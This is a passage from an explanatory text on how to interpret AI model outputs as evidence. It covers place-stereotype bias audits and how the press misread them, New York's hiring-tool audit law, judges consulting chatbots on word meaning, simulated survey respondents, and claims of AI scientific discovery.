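The scoring gives a zero both to refusals, which probably come from tuning, and to answers that change with the order of the pair, which suggest that the model has no steady preference. When either is common, fewer pairs decide the ranking, so the rankings that attract the most attention, on traits such as laziness, may be among the least well supported. The 16% covers only countries, so the rate for US states could be higher or lower.

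### Five explanations for the patterns

Kerche and colleagues sort the patterns in their maps into five types of bias, which often overlap.

| Type | What happens | Example from the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Places with little accessible text, especially in English, rank low | France came first for "better bread", and sub-Saharan Africa ranked poorly |
| Pattern | Answers follow the word pairings that are most common in text | Most African countries got the lowest ranks for "where is smarter" |
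| Averaging | Many different sources collapse into one simple story | Iran came first for poetry traditions, probably through Rumi and Hafez |
| Trope | Clichés survive tuning because they are not openly hateful | Costa Rica came first for "better vibes" |
| Proxy | Something countable stands in for something that is not | The US and Israel ranked high for "entrepreneurial spirit", possibly because of venture capital |

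The availability and pattern types are closely related to reporting bias. The availability type would affect the Estrel ferry, which has no local newspaper, and the pattern type would affect the Norvale ferry, which appears in print mostly when it is late.

The types are a reasonable reading of the maps, but the audit does not test them. The researchers could not see the training text, so they did not count how often it pairs Iran with poetry or France with bread. They describe their discussion as interpretive and leave comparing their rankings with other statistics to later papers. The explanations are also flexible enough to fit opposite results, since a shortage of text accounts for Western Sahara ranking at the bottom for musicians and a shortage of varied text accounts for Iran ranking at the top for poetry. Testing the types would require predicting a country's rank from a corpus before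 asking the model, which is possible with models whose training text is public.

The broad pattern does not depend on these explanations. For "where is smarter", every high-income country ranked in the top category, and no African country except Tunisia and South Africa ranked above the middle. Dismissing the audit because its questions were silly or its theory untested would mean ignoring a well-supported finding about how this model answers.

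### The ranking as fact

Readers misread bias audits in four ways. They take the model's ranking as fact, its output as its secret opinion, results from an old model as true of today's product, or an audit that finds no bias as proof of neutrality. Coverage of *The silicon gaze* shows how easily the first three mistakes happen.

The news site Axios adapted the story for several cities. *Study finds ChatGPT reflects stereotypes of U.S. cities and countries* covers Chicago, and *What ChatGPT secretly thinks about San Antonio* says only eight large US cities are smellier than San Antonio. The San Antonio article attributes most of these claims to ChatGPT, but adds "we're No. 1 for hospitality" without attribution. *What ChatGPT secretly thinks about San Diego* (2026) goes further and states as fact that the city "lacks" hard workers and affordable healthcare.

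A reporter could have checked whether San Diego's healthcare costs are high, because economists publish data on them. Nobody can check the claim about "hard workers" until somebody defines the term. The audit supports neither claim, because Kerche and colleagues did not compare any ranking with measurements, and they warn against reading their rankings as "correct" or "incorrect".

Reporters can make an association more convincing by offering a cause for it. Phoenix New Times' *Chat GPT has hidden biases* suggests that Phoenix ranks as annoying because of rush-hour traffic and bad drivers, and that Mesa ranks as pious because 13% of its residents are Mormon. The guess about Mesa may well be right, since the 13% figure is a measurement. But people can think of a local reason for almost any rank, and if Phoenix had ranked as the least annoying city, a reporter could have credited the sunshine.

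A claim can also change between versions. The Chicago article said that both benign stereotypes, such as "southern hospitality", and damaging ones, such as lazy southerners, would prevail in models. Axios' *What ChatGPT thinks about San Francisco* (2026) said instead that the benign stereotypes prevailed *over* the damaging ones. The ranking of lazy states, with the South near the bottom, counts against the later claim.

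It would also be a mistake to reject every ranking as false. Kerche and colleagues report that the audit's map of happier US states resembles maps of life expectancy and income, so parts of it may agree with measured data. For laziness, Gizmodo cites outside data from the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, showing that people in poverty are more likely to hold several jobs and to work longer, more irregular hours. This weakens the commonly assumed link between poverty and laziness, but the data don't rank the states, so they can't show which one should have come last.

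### The output as a secret opinion

Headlines with "secretly thinks" suggest that ChatGPT hides a view out of politeness and that the researchers extracted it. Gizmodo's headline says the researchers "jailbreak" the chatbot, meaning they got around its restrictions. Phoenix New Times writes that the bot has formed hidden biases "about you" and mentions the information residents feed into it, although the researchers asked it about cities and never about users.

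What the researchers actually did was less dramatic: they made the model pick a name whether or not it had any basis for choosing.

A single forced answer can mislead. In an early example from Brookings' *The politics of AI*, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both replied "Not support" to the statement that a universal basic income would be good policy, and also to the statement that it would be bad policy. Anyone who had tried only one of the statements would have been confident and wrong about the models' politics.

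Kayser-Bril tried the same kind of reversal on rankings of European cities. If a model ranked cities consistently by intelligence, its "most stupid" list should be roughly its "most intelligent" list upside down. Of the four open models, only Google's Gemma 3 produced lists that ran in opposite directions. Two others, Lucie and PLLuM, put Vienna or Stockholm at the top of almost any category. These two models seem to rank certain cities highly largely regardless of the adjective.

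GPT-4o mini did better on a similar test. Kerche and colleagues report that when they asked it which neighbourhoods were uglier, more ignorant or smellier, the results fitted the pattern they had found for beauty, with whiter and richer areas judged more favourably. So its answers depended on the meaning of the question, at least for neighbourhoods, and the association is real in the sense that it consistently shapes the output. The forced answer is still no more sincere than the refusal, because the model acquired both habits in training.

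Careful wording takes little effort. Kertai, in *Mapping ChatGPT's Comparisons of Places*, describes the same data as maps that "reflect the model's learned associations" and mentions that the researchers forced the chatbot to choose. Desmarais (2026), in *The Silicon Gaze*, correctly says in the headline that the rankings skew towards rich Western nations, but then reports as a finding that ChatGPT's "viewpoints" are shaped by its white, male, Western developers. Kerche and colleagues argue this but didn't test it, because they audited one company's model and had no model from a differently staffed company to compare it with.

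### An old model as today's product

OpenAI told Axios that ChatGPT is designed to be "objective by default" and to avoid endorsing stereotypes. It said that research relying on forced choices and older models does not reflect typical use or current behaviour, and that the company keeps improving how ChatGPT handles subjective comparisons. The San Francisco article left out the claim about improvements. Eastern Eye's *ChatGPT labels UK's poorer areas as 'most racist' and 'stupid'* reports that OpenAI told The Telegraph much the same and added that the latest product has "additional safeguards".

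The point about the model's age is correct. GPT-4o mini dates from 2024, and the researchers call ChatGPT a moving target whose rankings may shift. Cherwell's *Oxford study finds that ChatGPT reproduces global inequalities* (2026) notes that the University of Oxford was already offering its students ChatGPT-5 when the paper came out in January 2026. An article that says "ChatGPT thinks" in the present tense therefore describes a model that many of its readers no longer use.

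OpenAI's reply, as reported by news outlets, includes no test of a newer model. A company that wanted to show that the associations were gone could rerun the 2,450 questions about lazy states and publish the result, which would take much less work than the original audit. The extra safeguards might only make the model refuse more often, without removing the associations.

Kayser-Bril's experiment provides some indirect evidence. The four open models had different developers and training data, yet their rankings of cities were similar, with correlations between 0.47 and 0.77, so such rankings are unlikely to be a quirk of one old OpenAI model. However, OpenAI made none of the four, so the experiment can't show how its current models behave.

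OpenAI is also right about forced choice when it comes to ordinary chats. *The silicon gaze* says its questions imitate ordinary users, but its illustration undermines that claim. When the researchers typed "What is the best country in the world?" into ChatGPT's normal web page, ChatGPT gave a long answer with several criteria. The countries it listed were still all rich and mostly Western, so the lean remained without the forced choice. This is one answer to one question, and a fair test would need many.

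These models also have uses besides chat. Kayser-Bril thinks companies and public bodies are almost certainly using them to rank CVs or grant proposals. Software that sorts CVs needs short answers it can process, so a forced choice may be closer to that use than a conversation is. Kayser-Bril says far more research is needed to find out whether "Naples" on a CV would lower its rank.

### What the researchers warned against

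The paper's limitations section covers most of what the press got wrong. Kerche and colleagues write there that forced choices suppress ambiguity and nuance, that rankings may change as OpenAI updates its models, and that questions in other languages might reveal other biases. They also suggest testing any answer about a place by asking who is missing from it, which measurable proxy it may rely on, and whether it reads like a cliché. "Mississippi" does read like a cliché, and its proxy may be the old ranking by television hours and fast-food restaurants.

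In interviews, the researchers repeated the warnings. Matthew Zook told Cherwell of the risk of taking responses "at face value", and Mark Graham said readers should not treat them as neutral reflections of the world. Graham was less cautious in a comment that Eastern Eye quotes from The Telegraph, saying the outputs are "without doubt" stacked against poorer places with larger ethnic minority populations. The maps and lists do look that way, but the paper did not calculate how the outputs relate to income or ethnicity.

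The researchers also built a public website, inequalities.ai, with the rankings for every place. The University of Oxford's press release warns against treating a chatbot's outputs as neutral and, under the heading "Explore how ChatGPT sees your region", invites people to look up their own country, city or neighbourhood. In *Mapping geographical bias with GenAI*, Kerche describes the site as something for "anyone who reads the article". Those readers would know how the scoring works, but the press release also reached people who had not read the article.

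The site invited the misreading to some extent. The paper reports a pattern across many places, but a person who looks up San Antonio sees the position of just one. The phrase "how ChatGPT sees your region" is also close to "what ChatGPT secretly thinks about San Antonio". Axios encouraged the misreading by telling readers they could spend hours exploring the qualities ChatGPT attributes to their city.

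Publishing all the rankings lets anyone check whether the researchers picked unusual examples, and lets a reporter see that a city ranked as smelly also ranks first for hospitality. The site could have kept these benefits and lowered the risk of misreading by showing the exact question and each place's score, ties and refusals.

Some of the coverage repeated the researchers' caution. 101.1 The WIZ, a local radio station, ran a list of lazy states but told its audience that the rankings are not objective truths. It also said that the model ranked the states without refusing, which seems inconsistent with the paper, where laziness is among the topics that produced the most ties and refusals in comparisons between countries.

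### A clean audit as proof of neutrality

An audit that finds no disparity can be misread in the opposite way. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers from using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary. The city's rules for applying the law took effect on July 5, 2023, according to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* (2023).

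The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires the auditor to report two figures for each sex and each racial or ethnic group. The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants whom the tool passes. The impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool passes 24% of women and 30% of men, the impact ratio is 24 / 30 = 0.80 for women and 1 for men.

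US regulators have long used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.80 as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. A tool at exactly 0.80 is just above the range the rule flags. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.50 and keep using the tool without breaking that law, although it might be breaking other laws against discrimination.

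Some news outlets said the law made companies prove that their software "isn't sexist or racist". Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected this and similar claims along with every audit they could find, 116 in all. One vendor wrote that its audit ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor failed a tool.

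*Null Compliance* (2024) calls these documents disparate impact audits rather than bias audits, because they measure one kind of bias and cover only race and gender. They do not cover age, disability or pregnancy.

### What a ratio of 0.80 leaves open

An impact ratio describes an outcome but not its cause. A tool could pass a smaller share of women because it marks down the word "women's", as Amazon's did, or because the women who applied for one job had less experience in it. A ratio of 1 doesn't show that a tool is fair either, since the tool can pass equal shares of women and men while turning away better-qualified women.

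Sample size also matters. If the 24% and 30% come from 100 women and 100 men, the gap of 6 points has a margin of error of about 12, so chance alone could have produced it. One more woman passing would raise the ratio to 0.83, and one fewer would lower it to 0.77. With 10,000 of each, the margin shrinks to about 1.2 points, and the same ratio of 0.80 is strong evidence of a real gap.

For tools that score people instead of passing or rejecting them, the law uses the share of each group that scores above the median, or middle, score. Employers often set a much higher cutoff. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply, and 480 women and 520 men score above the median. The ratio of the women's share to the men's is 0.92. If the employer interviews only the top 200 applicants, 70 women and 130 men, the ratio for interviews is 0.54. The law requires only the first ratio, although both come from the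 same scores.

Many applicants don't state their race or sex, and the calculations leave them out, as happened in 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected. The researchers worked out how much the missing people could change a ratio by assuming that they all belonged to one group and that the tool either rejected all of them or passed all of them.

Suppose the tool passed 240 of 1,000 women and 30% of men, a ratio of 0.80, and another 500 applicants did not report their sex. If all 500 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's rate is 240 / 1,500 = 16% and the ratio falls to 0.53. If all 500 were women and the tool passed them, the women's rate is 740 / 1,500 = 49% and the ratio rises to 1.64. Under extreme assumptions like these, 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.80. When the researchers assumed that the applicants with missing data had the same mix of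 groups as the others, the share fell to 28%. They say the extreme case is unlikely, so the range mainly shows how uncertain some of the published ratios are.

The data may not come from the employer that publishes the audit. The law lets auditors pool records from several employers that use the same tool, and use test data if there are too few records. Of the audit reports in the sample, 75% used real records, 16% used test data and the rest were unclear. In one audit that used test data, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator. Random scores give every group about the same result, however biased the real tool may be.

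Of the 116 audits, 53% had at least one ratio below 0.80, and none of the low ratios came from comparing women with men alone. *Null Compliance* found that 96% of the ratios in 13 earlier audit reports were above 0.80. Both figures can be right because the first counts audits and the second counts ratios, and a report contains many ratios, about 30 on average in the earlier sample. If 4% of ratios are low and they fall at random, a report with 30 of them has a 71% chance of containing at least one low ratio.

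One low ratio is weak evidence that a tool discriminates. Small groups produce extreme ratios by chance, and in 59% of the cases with a low ratio, Gerchick and colleagues saw no clear trend in which group did worse. In the other 41%, a non-white group had a rate below four-fifths of the white group's. A low ratio that recurs year after year in a large sample is much more concerning than a single low ratio among thirty.

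### Who checks the audits

Employers decide whether their own software counts as an automated tool under the law. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest US companies, although more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report. Some of that software may fall outside the law, so a missing audit doesn't show that a company is breaking the law or that it has no automated tool.

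In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published a review of how the city enforces the law. The review called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the city's compliance checks, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's guide for employers, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), reports that DiNapoli's staff looked at 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches, where the city's department had found one. The department has agreed to adopt most of the review's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, published on the blog of a consulting firm that carries out bias audits.

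Possible breaches of a publishing rule by 17 companies show that a job applicant cannot assume anyone has checked the audit on an employer's website. They don't show that the companies use biased software. Rejecting all such audits would also be a mistake, because an audit with real records, large groups and little missing data is still the best public evidence about a particular tool.

### Reporting an audit

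A reporter or reader can use this checklist for an audit of a chatbot or a hiring tool:

- Name the model and the dates of the test. "GPT-4o mini, spring 2025" tells readers more than "ChatGPT".
- Print one question in full, including any instruction that stopped the model from declining.
- Give the number of answers behind the result in the story, which may be a tiny part of the audit.
- Put ties, refusals and people with missing data next to the result, and give the score or the two underlying rates as well as the rank or ratio.
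- Look for the opposite question. If the model named a city as both the laziest and the hardest-working, the ranking is not about work.
- Say whether anyone compared the result with a measurement. If nobody did, write that the audit doesn't show whether the association is true.
- List what the audit left out, such as other languages, age, disability or the decisions that people make after the tool has finished.
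- Say who carried out the audit and who paid for it. If the company disputes the result, say whether it offers a test of its own.
- Use verbs for what the model did, such as "picked" or "ranked". "Thinks", "believes" and "admits" add a claim that the audit did not test.

A headline has no room for all of this, but it can avoid the worst errors. "What ChatGPT secretly thinks about San Antonio" could become "Made to choose, a 2024 OpenAI model often picked San Antonio as the 'smellier' city". The new version is duller, but readers learn from it that the model had to choose, that the model is old, and that "smellier" was a word in the question, not an observation about the city.

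## Model answers as evidence in research, law and science

Bias audits examine the model itself, but judges, social scientists and laboratory researchers usually consult a model to learn about something else, such as the meaning of a word, the opinions of voters or the behaviour of a virus. The answer's value as evidence depends on how directly the model's training text bears on the question.

### A trampoline and the word "landscaping"

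James Snell, a landscaper in Alabama, sank a trampoline into the ground in a family's back garden. A girl later fell off it and hit her face on the wooden edge, and her father sued. Snell's insurer covered injuries arising from "landscaping" but refused to defend the claim because it did not consider installing a trampoline to be landscaping. In *James Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company* (2024), three federal appeals judges on the Eleventh Circuit ruled for the insurer without deciding what "landscaping" means. They relied on Snell's insurance application, which Alabama law treats as part of the policy, because he had ticked "No" when it asked about building playground or recreational equipment.

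One of the three judges, Kevin Newsom, agreed with the result but wrote separately about the question the court had avoided. Newsom is a textualist, a judge who interprets legal documents by the ordinary meaning of their words. Dictionaries had not settled whether landscaping has to involve plants or improve how a place looks. When Newsom looked at photographs of the pit and the finished trampoline, he felt that the work was not landscaping but could not explain why.

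A clerk then asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". The reply covered paths, fences and water features as well as plants, and practical as well as decorative purposes. When the clerk asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline is landscaping, ChatGPT said it can be.

Newsom proposed that judges consider such answers as "additional datapoints" alongside dictionaries and other tools, and wrote that no judge should mechanically apply a chatbot's definition to the facts. In a later case, *United States v. Deleon*, the court had to decide whether threatening someone with a gun counts as "physically" restraining them. Newsom asked GPT, Claude and Gemini ten times each what "physically restrained" means. According to The Decoder's *Ordinary chatbot answers could be an asset in court, judge suggests*, the models' answers consistently described tangible force, through contact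 or a device, and agreed with the dictionary definitions.

### Why text could be the right evidence

Newsom's main argument is that GPT-3.5 Turbo learned from 400 to 500 billion words, ranging from novels to comment threads, and that ordinary meaning is a matter of how people use words. If people often write "landscaping" about patios and ponds, that usage is what a textualist is looking for, but frequent writing about lazy Mississippians is not evidence of how Mississippians live, so word meaning is one of the few subjects on which a learned association could come close to a finding.

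The usual tools have weaknesses too. A quoted dictionary definition depends on which definitions the editors included and which dictionary the judge chose. *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?* (Waldon, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which people overestimated how many others shared their reading of a legal text, so a judge's own intuition is an unreliable guide to how others read it. Surveys would measure ordinary meaning more directly, and Chief Justice John Roberts once remarked during a hearing that the most useful method would probably be to poll 100 ordinary speakers. Newsom calls surveys "wildly impractical" for everyday use because judges have neither the time nor the money.

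Newsom also concedes that people who seldom write online contribute little to a model's training data. Merriam-Webster defines "toboggan" as a sled and, mainly in the South and Midland of the United States, as a stocking cap, but ChatGPT gave only the sled. Older laws pose another problem, because courts read a law by what its words meant when legislators adopted it, and a model trained mostly on recent web pages may not show what a word meant in 1791.

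### Using a word and talking about it

Waldon and colleagues, who work in linguistics, computer science and law, argue that judges should not ask chatbots directly what a legal text means. One of their reasons is that the language chatbots learn from is less ordinary than Newsom supposed. Developers tune chatbots on artificial exchanges, some written by other models, and on ratings of replies. In one public set of ratings from the chip company Nvidia, a model offered "ring", "wing", "king" and "stung" as rhymes for "flung". Raters gave the answer three out of four for helpfulness and two out of four for correctness.

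Waldon and colleagues picked out only a few striking examples like this one, and they did not measure whether bad ratings make a chatbot's definitions worse. They cite work by the law professor Jonathan Choi in which the effect of tuning on such questions varied with the model and the question.

Their deeper objection would hold even with perfect tuning data. A chatbot asked for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" probably relies largely on what people have written *about* words, in dictionaries, textbooks and language forums. It does not count how people used the word in its corpus. Some of the writing about words is wrong. One forum user advised that "any" should always go with a singular noun, which "I have not eaten any blueberries" disproves. So a judge who consults a chatbot because the dictionaries disagree may get an answer that blends dictionary definitions.

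A model's answers can also conflict with its own word predictions. Waldon and colleagues cite experiments by Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy in which models generally gave grammatical sentences a higher probability than ungrammatical ones, but could answer differently when asked whether a sentence was good English. A model might therefore assign a very low probability to the phrase "landscaping work such as installing recreational equipment" and still answer "yes" to Newsom's question.

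A judge who wants evidence of how people use a word can search a collection of dated texts and read the examples, a method called corpus linguistics. Newsom objects that whoever builds the collection chooses what goes into it. The same is true of a chatbot's training data, but the developer usually keeps the contents secret.

Both methods are subject to reporting bias. Few people write about sinking a trampoline into a lawn, so a corpus could contain almost no examples of "landscaping" used for that job even if most speakers would accept the word. A lack of examples is therefore weak evidence that a use is wrong.

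### Small changes and opposite answers

Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, put Newsom's two questions to GPT-3.5 and got the opposite answer, that installing a trampoline "is not typically considered landscaping". They traced part of the difference to chance wording in the chatbot's first reply that had nothing to do with trampolines. If its definition included "ordinary meaning", the ratio of "yes" to "no" answers about the trampoline fell by about 30%. If its list of examples began with "such as" instead of "including" or "for example", the ratio rose by about 33%.

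Repeating the question reveals this kind of chance variation. Waldon and colleagues report that Thomas Lee and Jesse Egbert ran Newsom's prompt through ChatGPT 100 times. It answered "yes" 68 times, "could be, but not in the traditional sense" 18 times and "could be, under certain conditions" 14 times. Waldon and colleagues present this as inconsistency, though none of the answers was a flat "no". "Yes, with reservations about a third of the time" is a plausible description of a borderline case, and it gives a judge more information than any single answer. Newsom also mentions asking many times and reporting the percentage in his opinion, citing Christoph Engel and Richard McAdams, whose draft *Asking GPT for Ordinary Meaning* appeared shortly before the ruling.

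Asking a model the same question repeatedly does not correct for wording that pushes it towards an answer. Waldon and colleagues asked a small open model, Ministral, whether installing an in-ground trampoline is "landscaping", and it said yes, more precisely "hardscaping". When they added "If not, what would you call it?", the model answered that such a job is not typically landscaping. They ran each wording once on this one model, and they offer the result as a demonstration of the risk, not a measure of it. But lawyers have a strong incentive to search for wordings that help their case, and a judge who sees only the final question would not know how many others the lawyer had tried. Newsom replies that lawyers can shop for dictionaries too, and that judges should publish their prompts.

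The order of the options and the names of the parties can also change a model's answer. Grimmelmann and colleagues turned a dispute over which of two divorce filings counted into a multiple-choice question. GPT-3.5 chose option A 91% of the time whichever filing was listed as A, and Claude 3 Sonnet chose it 96% of the time in one order and 94% in the other, so their choices held no information about the filings. GPT-4 Turbo seemed less sensitive to order, but its probability of immediately choosing the second filing rose from 18% when Mark was paying Jennie to 49% when the names were swapped.

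A published prompt doesn't show every choice that can affect a result. The law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman used embeddings to ask whether "flood" in an insurance contract includes man-made floods, an issue in litigation after Hurricane Katrina. They measured how close the contract's clause was to various natural and man-made causes, and concluded that the distinction made little difference. Grimmelmann and colleagues reran the code, changing two technical settings to alternatives they considered equally reasonable. The four combinations of settings gave four different results, one of which reversed the conclusion. Rerunning the code with its original settings would not have revealed the problem.

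### Comparing models with ordinary readers

A perfectly repeatable method can still measure the wrong thing. Grimmelmann and colleagues imagine a flawless survey that asks people who eat breakfast cereal how hot the sun's surface is. It would measure their opinions, not the sun's temperature. But a textualist looking for a word's ordinary meaning wants to know what people like these think it means, so a model's answers can be checked against theirs.

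In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models 138 invented disputes based on real insurance contracts, such as whether a satellite navigation device in a car is a car "accessory". More than 1,300 native English speakers in the United States had already judged whether the policy covered each loss. The researchers worded the questions in nine ways, which included swapping "yes or no" for "no or yes" and asking whether the policyholder was *not* covered.

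The 15 models each judged the same 138 disputes under nine wordings. In 2,061 of the 2,070 pairings of model and dispute, the model's verdict changed at least once across the wordings. With the plainest wording, three models each gave the same verdict on every dispute.

The 2,061 figure makes the models look worse than they were, because a single changed verdict in nine counts as a failure and some of the wordings would confuse people too. In one, the reader must say whether they disagree with the statement that someone is not covered. GPT-4, the strongest model in the test, gave the same verdict in at least seven of the nine wordings for 125 of the disputes, or 91%. Most of the other models were small or lightly tuned. Purushothama and colleagues chose them to test the claim that learning from a vast amount of text is enough, so the experiment provides little evidence about the models of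 late 2026.

At its best, GPT-4 matched the majority of human readers on 83% of insurance disputes. The test favoured the model, because the researchers used the human answers to set the cutoff between its "yes" and "no". Always answering "covered" would have matched the majority 61% of the time. In one dispute, a sculptor fills a bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint ruins the walls. The policy covers a sudden flow of water from "an internal source". GPT-4 strongly favoured "covered", but only 17% of people agreed.

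Purushothama and colleagues consider one error in six too many for a court. Their experiment does not show whether that is worse than current practice, because no judge worked through the same 138 disputes with a dictionary. People are bad at estimating how others read a text, so a judge might not reach 83% either.

Several writers propose uses that fall between relying on models and banning them. Miller, in *Extraordinary Meaning*, suggests generating large numbers of definitions and looking for shared patterns, which might reveal aspects of a question that nobody had considered. Waldon and colleagues would let judges use a chatbot to suggest overlooked arguments. This relies much less on the model, since a judge can assess an argument on its merits whatever its source. Colorado Lawyer's *The Plain and Ordinary Meaning of Insurance Contracts*, published in August 2026, still takes Newsom's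 opinion as its starting point and treats models as useful but subject to error and bias.

### A dog in a hot car

*Ross v. United States*, a February 2025 ruling by the D.C. Court of Appeals, shows how the value of a chatbot's answer depends on the question. The court was reviewing Niya Ross's conviction for cruelty to animals. Ross had left a dog in a car for over an hour on a day that reached 98°F (37°C). The government had not proved how hot the car was, but argued that everyone knows a dog would suffer in those conditions.

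The National Law Review reports that Judge Joshua Deahl, who would have upheld the conviction, described the heat and the length of time to ChatGPT and asked whether it was beyond a reasonable doubt that such conditions would be likely to harm a dog. ChatGPT answered, "Yes, beyond a reasonable doubt". The answer repeated the legal standard from the question but was not based on any evidence about Cinnamon.

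The majority overturned the conviction. Ross had parked in the shade with all four windows open by three to five inches, and an animal control officer testified that the dog "looked fine". In a footnote, the majority replied with its own ChatGPT query, about the value of a ten-year-old Dodge Intrepid. The same court had once ruled the evidence insufficient to prove that a stolen car of that model and age was worth at least $1,000. ChatGPT valued such a car at $3,000 to $5,000, in equally certain terms.

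One question in the case was whether people generally believe that a dog suffers in a hot car. A model trained on what people write has some bearing on that, though the majority and Deahl both doubted that ChatGPT is a good measure of common knowledge. The other question was whether this dog suffered, or would have suffered, that afternoon. Answering it required evidence about the shade, the windows and the dog's behaviour, which general text could not provide.

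### Simulated survey respondents

Social scientists have used models to answer surveys in place of people. In *Out of One, Many* (2023), Argyle, Busby and colleagues gave GPT-3 short first-person descriptions of real participants in the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey, and had it predict how each would vote. It put support for the Republican candidate at 39% in 2012, 43% in 2016 and 47% in 2020, compared with 40%, 48% and 41% in the survey. GPT-3's training data ended in 2019, so it did not include the 2020 result.

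These results prompted much interest in "silicon samples", but votes are easy to predict. The descriptions included each person's party, and most Americans vote for their own party's candidate, so a rule that used party alone would also have done well.

Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, had ChatGPT play survey participants and rate how warmly they felt towards various social groups. The averages were close to those of real people, but the answers varied less. Comparing only the averages would also have missed errors in how feelings relate to characteristics such as age and party. When the researchers estimated these relationships from the simulated answers, 48% of the estimates differed significantly from those based on real answers, and in about a third of those cases the relationship was reversed.

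Part of the reason may be that training rewards likely answers. Suppose 55% of a group would answer "yes" to a question. If a model gives the most likely answer for each simulated member, 100% of the simulated answers will be "yes".

In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson (2025) compared four models with 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities. The models' answers on behalf of a group varied less than the answers of its members, which Wang and colleagues call flattening. The models' answers also tended to resemble what outsiders imagine the group would say more than what members say about themselves. Making the model's word choice more random reduced the first problem, and describing a simulated person by a name typical of a group, instead of a label such as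 "Black man", reduced the second. Neither change removed the problem completely. Wang and colleagues accept simulated answers for trying out a questionnaire, but not as a replacement for people whose identity matters to the question.

Other tests are more favourable. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 predict 476 effects from 70 survey experiments in the United States. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects, and 0.90 for experiments that had not been published by the end of its training, so memory cannot explain the success. But GPT-4 exaggerated the size of the effects, which the correlation does not measure.

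Kozlowski and colleagues used a model trained on text from before 2020 to simulate how American liberals and conservatives would respond to the COVID-19 pandemic. In the 2024 version of the study, the simulations reproduced the real differences between the two sides in 84% of cases. The researchers concluded that responses to the pandemic had largely followed existing political divisions, such as those over freedom and trust in institutions. The model's learned associations were good evidence here because people had been writing about those divisions for years.

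Zhao and colleagues, whose models produced false differences between groups looking at inkblots, regard partisan reactions as especially easy to simulate because party positions are entrenched and public, which makes real people's responses unusually predictable. They add that some earlier tests may have suffered from leakage, meaning that the answers were already in the training data. The two sets of results are compatible, because simulation works best where a group has already argued about something similar in print and worst where nobody has, which is also where researchers can learn the most from a survey.

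### Retrieval taken for discovery

Paul Erdős left hundreds of mathematical problems, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a website listing which are open. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". "Open" on the website meant that Bloom did not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the problems.

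Weil deleted the post. Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher who had also publicised the results, acknowledged that the model had found only existing solutions, but pointed out that the mathematical literature is hard to search. That is a fair defence of the tool, because old proofs can sit for decades in a paper with a different title and vocabulary, and finding one saves mathematicians from proving the result again. The announcement was wrong about who had solved the problems, but the solutions were real, so anyone who dismissed them because of the announcement would have been wrong about the mathematics.

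AI has since solved open problems, including the exponent of matrix multiplication, and a computer has checked that proof. A correct proof may not be new, so novelty has to be checked separately. That was easy in this case, because an earlier proof that the exponent is 9/4 would have ended a long and well-known search. A thorough literature search matters much more for problems that few people work on.

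Novelty is harder to judge in biology. In February 2025 Google introduced its AI co-scientist, in which several copies of its Gemini model propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London tried it on a question they had already answered in unpublished laboratory work. Some stretches of DNA that spread between bacteria build their own protein shells but need tails from viruses to enter a cell. The question was how the same stretch could turn up in many species of bacteria. The team had found that it picks up tails from different viruses, and that each type of tail lets it enter different species.

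After two days, the co-scientist ranked this explanation first. Penadés told the BBC he was so surprised that he asked Google whether it had access to his team's computers, and Google said it did not. News reports contrasted the two days with the years the researchers had needed.

New Scientist then pointed out that the material given to the system included a 2023 paper by the same team, which described how these stretches of DNA take tails from viruses. Penadés replied that the pieces had all been published separately and the system had put them together. Both descriptions fit the facts, because the 2023 paper had already described the taking of tails, but the idea that the tails could come from viruses that infect other species was new.

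Using an unpublished result was a good test because the system could not have copied the full answer, but it was only one test. The question already directed the system towards whatever lets the DNA enter many species, and different tails are a natural guess for a reader who knows about the stolen tails. A stronger test would collect many unpublished results, give a model and a group of specialists the same papers, and count the wrong hypotheses as well as the right ones. Comparing the system's two days with the researchers' several years is misleading, because the system produced only a hypothesis, while much of the researchers' time went on the experiments needed to establish it as a finding.

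### The illusion of objectivity

Lisa Messeri, an anthropologist, and Molly Crockett, a psychologist, give a general account of these mistakes in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024). They describe several roles that scientists imagine for AI, including an "oracle" that searches and summarises the literature and a "surrogate" that stands in for human participants. They argue that in each role researchers risk an illusion of objectivity. Researchers may believe that the tool has no standpoint, or represents every standpoint, when it reflects the standpoints of its training data and developers. This illusion resembles the machine heuristic, but the people at risk are those whose job is to question evidence.

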